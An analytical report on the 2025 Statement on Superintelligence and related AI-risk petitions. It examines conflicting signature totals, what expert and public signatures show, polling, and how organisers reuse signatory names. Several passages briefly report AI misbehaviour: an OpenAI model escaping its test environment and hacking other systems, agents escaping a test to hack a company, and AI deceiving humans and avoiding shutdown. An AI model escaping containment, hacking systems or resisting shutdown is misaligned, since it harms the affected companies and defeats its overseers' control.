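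| By 27 October | 32,214 | thezvi | Everyone |
| Late October | over 50,000 | CAIS | Everyone |
| About 31 October | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute | Everyone |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute | Everyone, including 5,000 from Ekō |

The date of the 65,000 figure is an inference. FLI reminded readers in its October newsletter that they had three weeks left before a deadline on 21 November, so the newsletter probably went out around 31 October. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, provides a rough independent check. Manifold's *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween* (2025) covered the total at the end of 31 October, including Ekō's signatures, and resolved at between 30,000 and 99,999. The range is wide, but it rules out a six-figure total on the statement's site at that point.

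Even FLI's newsletter is inconsistent about the number of signatures, which is "Over 65,000" in the title, "65,000+" in the summary and "almost 65,000" in the article itself. The true number was presumably very close to 65,000, so nobody was badly misled, but only the article puts it below 65,000, and fewer people will read the article than the title or summary.

One figure is far out of line with the others. *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), a blog post dated 24 October, gives 3,193 signatories "by noon on October 23", although FLI had announced more than 15,000 the day before. The post presents 3,193 as the number of people who had signed and gives no source for it. The number might be an accurate count of something narrower, such as the names FLI had published by then, but it is not a reliable total, despite its precision.

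Counts of particular groups go out of date too. FLI's launch release mentioned five Nobel laureates, and its newsletter at the end of the month mentioned eight. CAIS's newsletter gave the new total of over 50,000 signatures but still mentioned five laureates. Three more may have signed in the few days between the two newsletters, but CAIS more likely took the five from the release. Combining a new total with an old laureate count makes the laureates look like a slightly smaller share of the list than they were.

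### FLI's two totals

FLI's main site shows a signature total for the statement in a panel beneath the pages of older letters, and that total differs from the one on the statement's own site.

| Date of the copy | Total shown | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | 106,385 | Future of Life Institute, main site |
| 12 February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main site |
| 5 April 2026 | 106,385 | Future of Life Institute, main site, Asilomar page |
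| 17 June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main site |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, statement's own site |
| 15 August 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main site |
| 14 November 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main site |

The totals of 134,015 and 71,390 differ by 62,625, nearly as much as the smaller total. FLI does not explain the difference or mention on either site that the other has a different number.

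As FLI reports them, Ekō's 5,000 signatures don't explain the gap between the 71,390 on the statement's site and the 134,015 on the main site, because the smaller total already includes them. Growth over time doesn't explain it either, because the main site already had more than 106,000 in December 2025, and the smaller total dates from the following July.

The main site's Asilomar page was almost certainly displaying an old number. Its stored April copy has the same total as the December copy, although another page had shown 134,015 in February. The total is very unlikely to have fallen by exactly 27,630 and then risen by the same amount. This assumes that the dates of the stored copies are right.

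The higher figure also seems to have stopped updating. It rose by almost 400 a day between December and February, then stayed the same for nine months. But an outdated total is normally too low, so this doesn't explain why the main site has the higher one.

The choice of total affects comparisons. FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause had 31,810 signatures in the December copy. The Statement on Superintelligence has 2.2 times as many by one total and 4.2 times as many by the other. Within five days of the Statement's launch, thezvi had already counted 32,214 signatures, more than the pause letter's total.

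Until FLI explains the discrepancy, "more than 70,000" is the safest description, because it is true of both totals. The 71,390 figure is also better documented, because FLI says what part of it came from Ekō. FLI gives no breakdown of the 134,015, and anyone who quotes it should at least add that it comes from FLI's main site and dates from February 2026 or earlier.

### How quickly people signed

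Most of the statement's 71,390 signatures appear to have come soon after its launch. FLI had more than 15,000 on the first day, about a fifth of the total, and about 91% by the end of October, nine or ten days after the launch. Over the next nearly nine months, it added only about 6,400, or 24 a day on average.

The main site's total of 134,015 signatures implies a longer campaign. If it is right, FLI gained more than 41,000 between the end of October and 4 December, about 1,200 a day, and another 27,630 by 12 February. Just under half of the total would then have come in the first ten days.

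| | If 71,390 is right | If 134,015 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Signed on launch day | at least 21% | at least 11% |
| Signed by about 31 October | about 91% | about 49% |
| Added after October | about 6,400 | about 69,000 |

In both versions, signing starts very fast and then slows sharply. They differ on whether the statement kept attracting people after the launch coverage ended, which is what a campaigner would most like to know. FLI's published figures aren't enough to settle it.

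The FLI newsletter that gave the 65,000 figure also appealed for more signatures. Going by the statement's own total, the appeal persuaded at most about one in nine of the newsletter's 60,000 subscribers, even if every later signature came from it. The true share was probably smaller, because some later signers must have come from elsewhere. Many subscribers had probably already signed in the first week, since they would be among the first to hear about the statement, so the response to the appeal doesn't show that they disagreed with it.

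FLI has not said how the other signers found the form, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of them read about Prince Harry in a newspaper or already followed people who worry about AI. Besides the press coverage, the newsletter mentions a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to sign. The number would be weaker evidence if most signers already followed people who worry about AI, because they would have been much easier to persuade.

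### Growth on a reviewed list

The Red Lines organisers' counts have grown far more slowly than FLI's. The call launched in September 2025 with over 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations. Ten months later, on 30 July 2026, it had more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations. FLI sometimes gained more signatures in an hour on the day its statement launched than the Red Lines call gained in those ten months.

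The pool of eligible people is small and the organisers recruited many of them before the launch, so the difference doesn't show that interest in red lines was weak. The organisers also review each submission, so the count depends on how strictly they judge. A rise of ten people a month could mean that ten eligible people applied, or that a hundred applied and the organisers accepted ten.

The organisers count people and organisations separately, which avoids one of FLI's problems, since readers don't have to guess whether a total of 390 includes both. They also say "more than", which suits a list that changes by a few names at a time. Readers who want the exact number can count the names themselves, which is practical for 300 names but not for 71,390.

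## What separating experts from the public does to credibility

Calling a hybrid statement credible could mean that many experts hold its view, that many citizens hold it, or that the organisers have been honest about who signed. A statement can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so the word "credible" alone is not very informative. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), who studied how people combine estimates from several sources, warned against using the word loosely. They found that the weight people give an estimate depends chiefly on the source's expertise, but also on whose side they take. People who took the buyer's side gave more weight to low estimates, and those who took the seller's gave more weight to high ones.

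Different parts of a hybrid statement bear on the three questions.

| Question | Part of the statement that bears on it | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do many experts agree? | Names and counts of people with relevant expertise | The number of experts in the field, and how many of those who agree would sign |
| Do many citizens agree? | Signatures from the public form | The views of people who did not sign |
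| Are the organisers honest about who signed? | Identity checks, labels and separate counts | The rule behind the labels, and a way to check it |

Separating experts from the public helps most with honesty. Although it adds no signatories, it lets readers see which signatures show expert agreement and which show public support.

Without separate counts, people who repeat the total often describe every signatory as an expert. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post about American opinion on AI, says that "over 33,700 experts" signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter of 2023 that called for a pause, but that was the total for everybody who signed. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) makes a similar mistake in its headline, although its first sentence correctly describes the signatories as AI experts and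 public figures. Labels don't prevent such errors, since some writers counted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as AI researchers even when FLI had listed them under a different heading. But a sceptical reader can catch the error only if the organisers publish separate numbers.

### What 120 researchers' signatures could mean

Even an honest count of expert signatories is weak evidence of how many experts agree. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 120 sign a statement.

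| | Researchers who agree | Share of those who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular view, few sign | 6,000 (60%) | 2% | 120 |
| Minority view, many sign | 1,000 (10%) | 12% | 120 |

A list of 120 signatures from a field of 10,000 researchers could belong to a statement with majority support or to a fringe position. The number of signatures is the number of researchers, times the share who agree, times the share of supporters who sign, and readers usually know only the result. If everyone who signed agrees with the text, at least 1.2% of the field must agree. There is no useful upper limit, because all 10,000 might agree while only 1.2% sign.

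The signing rate also depends heavily on the organisers. If they email twice as many sympathetic researchers and the rate in the first case rises from 2% to 4%, the list grows to 240 names although nobody has changed their mind. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of the earliest supporters of the 2023 letter, reports that FLI personally asked the first few hundred signatories to sign. It also warns against assuming that they agreed with every line, so "agree" in the illustration is a simplification, because some of the 120 would have signed with reservations.

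Public signatures don't make the count of expert signatories easier to interpret. If 70,000 teachers, nurses and plumbers add their names, the number of researchers in the field and the share who agree stay the same. A large public total might persuade a few more researchers to sign, but the changed signing rate would leave the count just as hard to interpret. The Asilomar principles have the same problem, although FLI at least counted researchers separately there.

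Organisers could easily narrow the gap by publishing how many researchers they invited. "We asked 400 and 120 signed" would be far more informative than 120 on its own, although the organisers would still have picked the 400, and someone who ignored an email does not necessarily disagree.

A survey solves more of the problem because its researchers know how many people they asked. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews several. In the largest survey of AI researchers it cites, respondents gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Another study found that AI experts and US voters both favoured regulation, but voters considered risks to society as a whole more likely and more serious. If that difference is real, a combined total will tend to exaggerate how worried the experts are.

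### Consensus, buy-in and a poll

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, that seem almost designed to match its two kinds of signatory, the scientists at the top of the list and the people who sign through the form. But no list of signatures could show that either condition had been met.

On the scientific condition, a short list of names can still show that there is no consensus yet. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, wrote in the launch release that scientists must still work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". When he, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell all think that, nobody can reasonably claim that the field broadly agrees superintelligence would be safe. But three eminent objectors don't show that most AI researchers want a prohibition.

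The public signatures are harder to use as evidence. As with the Asilomar principles, the form has no way to record disagreement, so the total counts only supporters. Even if all 71,390 signers on the statement's site were American, they would be less than 0.03% of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. Most of the rest have probably never heard of the statement, so the absence of their signatures doesn't mean they disagree.

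The Future of Life Institute (FLI) measured public opinion with a poll and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) on 19 October, three days before the statement's launch. According to the polling firm's slides, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The reported margin of error is 2.2 points for the full sample and larger for subgroups. It covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for ways that people who answer a text message about AI may differ from people who ignore it.

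Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many AI researchers thought it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that people disagreed about whether anyone should develop it. Respondents also rated a set of benefits and risks, then chose from several positions.

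| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Positions that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder, probably unsure | about 4% |

The 30% and 34% come from Transformer's report of the poll and add up to the 64% that FLI quotes. The 11% is the 16% whom Bryson Gillette calls "bought in" minus the 5% who wanted the fastest option.

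The 64% figure looks fairly solid for American adults. The wording wasn't obviously loaded, and even if it had added ten points, the figure without them would still be a majority. Respondents saw both sides, and most rated the benefits as good reasons to develop superhuman AI and the risks as good reasons not to. Their answers may not be stable, though, because only half had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency before the survey.

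FLI's account of the 5% is less careful. It describes them as supporting "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But people who want development to go ahead through normal business processes presumably also accept roughly what companies do now, so support for the status quo could be as high as 16%. Max Tegmark went further in the launch release that Hardin wrote, subtracting 5 from 100 to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The remaining 95% didn't choose a race, but they include people who were unsure, had ambiguous views or were content with ordinary commercial development, and who may not oppose one.

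The pollster also didn't ask about the statement. thezvi reports "64% agreement on this" directly after quoting the statement's text, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the 64% as wanting "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe. The pollster's option refers to confirming that the technology is safe but doesn't specify who would confirm it, so a respondent could have had government inspectors or the company's own engineers in mind. The option also doesn't mention public buy-in or a legal prohibition. Most of the 64% would probably accept FLI's text, but that is a guess about people who answered a different question. One commenter on a forum post sharing the statement imagined that "global public opinion is similar", which a sample of American adults can't support.

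The poll is much better evidence of public opinion than the signatures, even allowing for its sponsor, because it includes people who disagree. Its subgroup results also depend on how expertise is measured. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But when respondents were grouped by job or by how they rated their own knowledge, the people closest to AI were the most permissive. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge.

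The two results are hard to combine into one account of what informed people think. People earned credit on the test for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so those who already worried about AI would tend to score well. The AI workers may know more than the test measures, or may have an interest in continuing AI development. They were also a small part of the sample, and their answers were not all consistent. Their most popular approach was heavily regulated development, so at least a few of them must have supported both heavy regulation and no regulation.

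### Reasons to put both groups on one statement

The argument for separating experts from the public is that readers should judge each group on what it knows. Hinton's opinion on whether anyone can control a superhuman system counts for far more than a schoolteacher's, but their signatures count equally as evidence of public buy-in, since each is one member of the public. A single total gives both signatures the same weight on both questions, which is wrong for the question of control.

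Supporters of the mixed design favor it mainly because its breadth makes the text harder to dismiss as one group's project and because it creates common knowledge.

A researcher who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues don't share the worry. Her silence then leads a worried colleague to think she isn't worried. Each could read privately that such worries are widespread and still not know whether the other had read it. A published list of signatories removes that doubt if each has seen it and knows the other has too. When the Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, it wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to overcome this.

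thezvi makes the fullest version of the argument, treating the statement as a first step towards policy, much as Scott Alexander did, and thinks that the necessary common knowledge clearly did not exist in October 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's recollection, in the same post, suggests why public opinion matters to the argument as well as expert opinion. He remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. If executives expect public anger to constrain them, then a visible sign of that anger may matter even if it contains no technical insight.

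This argument holds despite the problem with the 120 signatures. If the 120 researchers want to coordinate, for example by refusing to work on a particular project, they need to know who the others are. Whether they come from a sympathetic majority or a small minority matters much less to them than to a politician who wants to know what the profession thinks.

A poll can't fully replace the list here, because the respondents in the 64% are anonymous. Someone afraid of being the only worried person in the office learns from the poll that some colleagues probably share the worry, but not which ones. But a list creates common knowledge only among people who see it. One reader commenting on thezvi's post thought the public was exhausted by some twenty years of apocalyptic warnings on every subject, and that this one would "fall on deaf ears" until a real catastrophe occurred.

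The common-knowledge argument is a good reason to let both groups sign the same text, but not to publish only a combined total. A worried researcher wants to find other researchers, and a politician considering the issue wants to find people like their own voters. Both would find them more easily if the organisers sorted the names. FLI could therefore have kept its list just as broad and also published separate counts, as it did for Asilomar, though critics would then have quoted how small the researchers' share was.

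### Do readers add signatures up or average them?

A large number of public signatures could make the expert names more or less credible, depending on how readers combine the two. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a hybrid AI statement, for example by showing some people only the scientists' names and others the names plus the number of public signatures.

The closest experiments on AI messages don't test the effect of separating experts from the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different kinds of risk on 1,063 respondents. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group, which is discouraging for a statement about superintelligence, whoever signs it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that the effects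 of messages about agreement among scientists varied with how well people thought scientists could work together. It did not test public endorsement. The best evidence on combining expert and public endorsement comes from psychology and marketing.

In *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) asked 50 students to estimate the value of used cars. The students saw each car's "blue book" value (a standard price based on model, age and mileage) and an estimate from a friend who had spent half an hour inspecting and driving it. The friend was either an ordinary driver, someone who had taken car repair classes, or an expert mechanic.

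If people simply add evidence, the blue book should have the same influence whoever the friend is. If they average it, a more expert friend should leave the blue book with less influence, because the weights are shares of a fixed whole:

value = (blue book weight × blue book price + friend's weight × friend's estimate) ÷ (sum of the two weights)

The students averaged the two prices, giving the friend's estimate more weight when the friend knew more about cars. When the blue book price was $350 and the friend's estimate was $700, they valued the car at $449 on average if the friend was an ordinary driver, $525 if the friend had taken classes and $592 if the friend was an expert. The researchers calculated weights of 0.145, 0.303 and 0.745 for the three friends, against 0.255 for the blue book. Averaging the raw dollar amounts with those weights gives about $477, $540 and $611, each within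 $30 of the students' average valuation. In a second experiment, another 50 students rated how much they would like a person whom one or two acquaintances had described. Each description mattered less when there were two, which again fits averaging better than adding.

It would be easy to conclude that thousands of unknown names must dilute Hinton's. But that depends on what a reader is averaging.

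If readers average opinions, public signatories don't weaken the experts' influence, even if readers give them little weight, because everyone on the list endorses the same text. Suppose an undecided reader starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives this starting view a weight of 0.3. An expert at 90, with a weight of 0.7, moves the reader to 78. If the reader then learns that the public signatories are also at 90 and gives them a weight of 0.1, the average rises slightly, to about 79.

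If readers average how impressive the signatories are, adding a less impressive name makes a list look less distinguished, even if everyone on it agrees. A list containing only Hinton might score 90 for prestige, while a list containing Hinton and a stranger who scores 30 would average 60. This is presumably why the Center for AI Safety kept names below a certain level of prominence off its 2023 list.

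*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which people presenting something tended to include every favourable feature, while people evaluating it tended to average the features. For example, presenters expected a $15 book voucher to make a $1,750 scholarship seem more generous, but recipients thought the scholarship was less generous with the voucher than without it. An organiser who puts a total of 71,390 signatories next to Nobel laureates may be making the same mistake as the presenters.

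Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, tested the same idea on persuasion. They showed smokers either a US government list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest reasons from it. Smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, against 3.90 for those who saw all ten. In a separate group asked to plan such a campaign, 88% preferred the longer list. The study compared only 34 smokers, so the size of the effect could easily be wrong. A larger study of 107 students found the same pattern for reasons to vote, with a smaller gap, but only about 7% of the students emailed took part.

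These studies involve reasons and gifts, not signatures. Ten reasons take ten times as long to read as one, but the 71,390 signatures take up one line at the top of a page, and most visitors will never look at the names behind it. A single large number may not make them think of many unimpressive people.

*The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia, 2018) reports four studies in which people averaged when they judged one thing alone and added when they judged two side by side. Law professors who saw a single CV rated the candidate lower if it listed middling publications as well as a top one, but those who compared both versions rated the longer CV higher. A visitor who sees only FLI's page would therefore tend to average, while a journalist who compares it with the 2023 letter would tend to add, and would probably be impressed that the newer statement has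 more signatures.

Readers also differ in how much they care about an issue. Weaver and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for introducing a new exam. Students who expected to take the exam found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine bad ones, while students it wouldn't affect were more persuaded by the nine bad ones, apparently because they went by the number. By analogy, a large signature total should be most persuasive to people who glance at a headline and least persuasive to officials who have to make a decision and will look at who signed.

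In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported the dilution effect, in which people draw less confident conclusions from relevant information about someone when they also have irrelevant information. Public signatures are irrelevant information for a reader who wants to know what AI experts think.

Later researchers disagreed about why dilution happens, and their explanations have different consequences for labels. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that it comes partly from people's habit in conversation of assuming that whatever they are told is relevant. When organisers put the total number of signatures above the scientists' names, readers may reasonably assume that it bears on the same question. A clear label, such as "members of the public", could then undo some of the dilution by explaining what the number is for. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse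 the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart ran two experiments and concluded that the extra facts matter because they make a person seem a better or worse fit for a category. Depending on the facts, dilution could appear, disappear or reverse. On that account, a few thousand software engineers could make a list look more like an experts' warning, and Prince Harry could make it look less like one, even though none of them adds any knowledge of superintelligence.

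Researchers could test the real case cheaply by showing people the same 30-word text with the scientists only, with the scientists and one large total, or with the scientists and separate counts for researchers and the public. They could then ask respondents to estimate how many AI researchers and how many citizens agreed, and to rate their trust in the organisers. Asking only whether the statement was "credible" would again combine these separate judgments.

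### Endorsements from an unexpected side

Some of the headline names are there for their politics, such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom FLI listed near the top. Researchers have tested, mainly on climate change, whether endorsements from an unexpected political side persuade people.

*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an online experiment that the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs ran first with 970 people and then with 1,338. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician challenged the scientific consensus on climate change. Some also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Corrections from Republicans worked best. Among Republicans and independents, they raised belief that climate change is serious by as much as 15% more than the same correction from scientists.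 They also worked better among Democrats than corrections from Democratic politicians did.

UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* quotes the researchers' explanation that Republicans who contradict their party on the issue suffer for it. Listeners can see that these speakers have little to gain, so they take the claim more seriously. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, found something similar with 1,850 respondents. They attributed appeals about climate change to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists, and the Republican and military sources could strengthen the appeal. This gives some support for listing a retired admiral like Mike Mullen near the top of a statement's signatories.

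Those experiments measured opinions straight after reading, while a larger trial, *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), measured behaviour. In October 2021 the researchers spent $100,000 showing YouTube users in 1,014 US counties a 27-second video of Donald Trump discussing the COVID-19 vaccine in Fox News interviews. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 per county, or 104,036 in total. That would be cheap, at about a dollar each, but the evidence is weak. The one-tailed P value was 0.097, so a rise at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten if the video had no effect.

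FLI's case differs from all of these. Republicans who accept climate science contradict a party position that most Americans know about. The party had no such settled position on superintelligence in 2025, so it is unclear how much Bannon's signature surprised his audience or what he gave up by signing. The experiments also showed people one source at a time, whereas FLI's readers see Bannon and Susan Rice together. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether Rice's name would weaken the effect of Bannon's on a conservative reader or make his signature look like a bigger sacrifice, and so more convincing.

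The research firm Engagious used a less rigorous method but tested messages about AI. In July and August 2026, it ran dial tests with groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk had been one of Trump's most prominent supporters. Before the second round, the firm replaced the three names with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that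 the account had "a sizable persuasive effect".

These were focus groups, the firm does not name its client, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the result can't show that events persuade better than people. But it suggests that a famous name does little to persuade a listener who finds the warning implausible.

Some listeners may also trust no messenger. In FLI's poll, 69% named AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most on AI safety, while one in five trusted nobody. Bryson Gillette found that the share who trusted nobody was 29% among conservatives and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. An expert label is unlikely to reassure people in this last group, although they should be among the easiest for FLI to recruit as signatories. They also may not need a label to back a policy. In the first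 round of dial tests, participants supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

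## What organisers do with the signatures, and what followed

Once a statement is public, organisers use its two groups of signatories differently. Prominent signatories attract journalists and help organisers get meetings with ministers and diplomats. Organisers can contact public signatories again and quote their numbers to legislators. Organisers also use the famous names to recruit more of the public.

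### Recruiting the public

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) encourages supporters of its Statement on Superintelligence to recruit others with a sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*. The kit contains eight ready-made posts with the hashtag #KeepTheFutureHuman, which supporters can share by choosing a social network. Two of the posts invite people to join top AI experts, scientists, leaders and "creatives", and another invites them to join the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. FLI can therefore keep using its prominent signatories to recruit others after the launch coverage ends.

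The eight posts simplify the demand. Only two mention public buy-in and none mentions scientific consensus, although FLI's introduction to the kit gives both conditions. These omissions probably mislead few signers, since the statement is only 30 words long and anyone who clicks through will see it. One post wrongly claims that companies racing to build superintelligence have "0 rules to follow". The European Union's AI Act bans some applications, as the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines point out.

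Other campaigns have used FLI's list of signatories. A petition on Change.org, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, refers to the best-known ones in its title. In 2026, Team Human, whose pledge is led by YouTube creators, linked to the statement as evidence of expert support. FLI itself repeated the demand in a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

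| Text | Names it leads with | What signers ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | AI scientists and public figures | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Change.org petition | FLI's signatories | A ban until there are publicly reviewed global safety standards, a summit to create a binding treaty, and democratic input |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) | Organisations | Five groups of demands, including the 2025 prohibition with both its conditions |
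| #TeamHuman (2026) | YouTube creators | A global slowdown through international agreements |

Signatories have little control over how other people use their names. The Change.org petition describes "over 800 experts" who want an immediate global ban, but the 800 were prominent people of many kinds, including Prince Harry and Meghan. The petition also asks for a treaty and a summit, which FLI's text does not. So people who sign the petition to stand with the laureates are backing demands the laureates did not make when they signed FLI's text.

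It is unclear who started the petition. Change.org lists a few supporters as "petition advocates", including one named Robert K, and nothing in the text connects the petition with FLI. It appears to have 292 signatures, less than 0.5 per cent of the total on the statement's own site. Without FLI's publicity and mailing list, the borrowed names evidently attracted few signatures, though most petitions that nobody promotes stay small.

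### A signature with a postal code

Team Human's organisers ask signers for their name, email address, country and postal code. They use the postal code to send each signature to the signer's district representative, and they promise that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether CAIS has done so. Organisers can use the email address to ask signers for something else later, and Team Human immediately gives new signers a link to "What to do next".

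An ordinary signature is more useful to a legislator when it comes with a postal code. A member of Congress can't tell from the total of 71,390 signatures on FLI's statement how many signatories live in their district. If all of them lived in the United States and were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each district would have about 164. That is a tiny fraction of a district's more than 700,000 people, but those signatories cared enough to fill in a form and might also phone or vote. For this purpose, a schoolteacher in the district matters more than Geoffrey Hinton, who lives in Canada. Postal codes should help less in Brussels, because members of the European Parliament represent whole countries or large regions.

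The organisers argue that governments won't act until they see how much the public cares. They also cite polling in which 68% of voters back a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, so lawmakers who trust polls could already know this. Signatures also give lawmakers the names of constituents who hold the opinion strongly enough to act on it, which polls don't. That is a better argument for collecting them than any claim about what the public as a whole thinks.

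The figure of more than 300 million subscribers is much less useful, because watching a creator's videos doesn't mean agreeing with the statement. The figure also adds together the subscribers of each creator's channel, so someone who follows three of them is counted three times. Mark Rober's 83.1 million subscribers make up more than a quarter of the total.

The creators also signed for different reasons. The maker of Joseph's Machines cites the July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test and hacked a real company. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking. Someone with any of these concerns could reasonably favour slowing AI down, so a lawmaker who receives the signatures will know that the signers want a slowdown, but not which problem they most want solved.

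People who sign the pledge declare that they act "alongside a chorus of experts". Public signers are in effect vouching for a consensus among specialists, which their signatures cannot demonstrate. Team Human's organisers support the phrase by linking to FLI's statement and attributing that statement to "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state". FLI cited eight Nobel laureates at the end of October 2025, so almost all of those hundreds must be AI experts or heads of state.

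### Organisations before people

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens with 42 logos. The first belongs to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the second to the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA is sixth and Progressive Democrats of America eighth. FLI lists the declaration among its own projects, but its logo is fourteenth.

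Individuals signed as well. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) names Yoshua Bengio, Richard Branson and Susan Rice, all among the first ten names on the superintelligence statement. The new declaration is much broader. According to the article, it calls for an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated material, a refusal to treat AI systems as legal persons, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. FLI put the logos first even though it had these familiar names available.

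FLI does not seem to have explained this choice. The most likely reason is that organisations can do more than individuals after they sign. A teachers' union has staff, members in every state and existing contacts with legislators, whereas an individual such as Branson can mainly give interviews. Organisations also make political breadth easier to see. Readers have to know who Steve Bannon and Susan Rice are to see why their names together are surprising, but "Congress of Christian Leaders" and "Progressive Democrats of America" need little explanation.

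An organisation's logo on a statement shows that its leaders agreed to the text, but its members may not know the text exists. Counting every teacher in the American Federation of Teachers as a supporter would be no better than counting every subscriber to a YouTube channel. Several of the other logos belong to groups that already campaign on AI, such as ControlAI, PauseAI and Ekō, so their support is unsurprising.

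### Meetings with officials

The Red Lines organisers used their headline signatories mainly to approach governments. When the call launched in September 2025, CeSIA (2025) said the organisers would present it three days later at an AI Safety Connect event at UN headquarters. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the speakers included Finland's foreign minister, Singapore's digital minister and senior officials from India and South Korea. It also reports that two of the lead organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Niki Iliadis, discussed red lines with Anthony Aguirre of FLI.

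The famous signatories may have done little to secure this access. AI Safety Connect's two founders had also co-founded The Future Society, one of the groups behind the call, so the organisers had a sympathetic venue whoever signed. The officials' remarks in the article are also general. The Finnish minister, Elina Valtonen, said that countries must always deploy AI in accordance with human rights and humanitarian law, which a government can say without supporting a new prohibition.

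The organisers report that over the next six months they held six workshops, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi, and engaged with diplomats from over twenty countries. Participants included representatives of Brazil, India, Japan, Canada, Denmark, the UK and the EU, along with researchers from leading AI companies. The London event brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. This is a substantial programme for a small campaign, and an online signature count could not have replaced it, because diplomats need people to work through definitions with.

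According to the organisers, the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But one campaign organised or took part in all the workshops, and the examples in its FAQ now cover all six areas. People who attend a meeting about red lines will probably start from the examples the hosts have published, so the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the workshops were independent. Agreeing on a list of subjects is also much easier than agreeing on what to prohibit within each one.

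After the launch, Segerie made the larger claim that almost all countries favoured some red lines. He quoted China on keeping AI under human control and France on never leaving life-or-death decisions to autonomous weapons. He acknowledged that the United States had rejected "centralized global governance", but noted that Donald Trump had offered to pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The claim is weak enough that it may well be true, since every country could favour some red line without any two favouring the same one. Governments had also been debating autonomous weapons long before the call.

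### The deadline at the end of 2026

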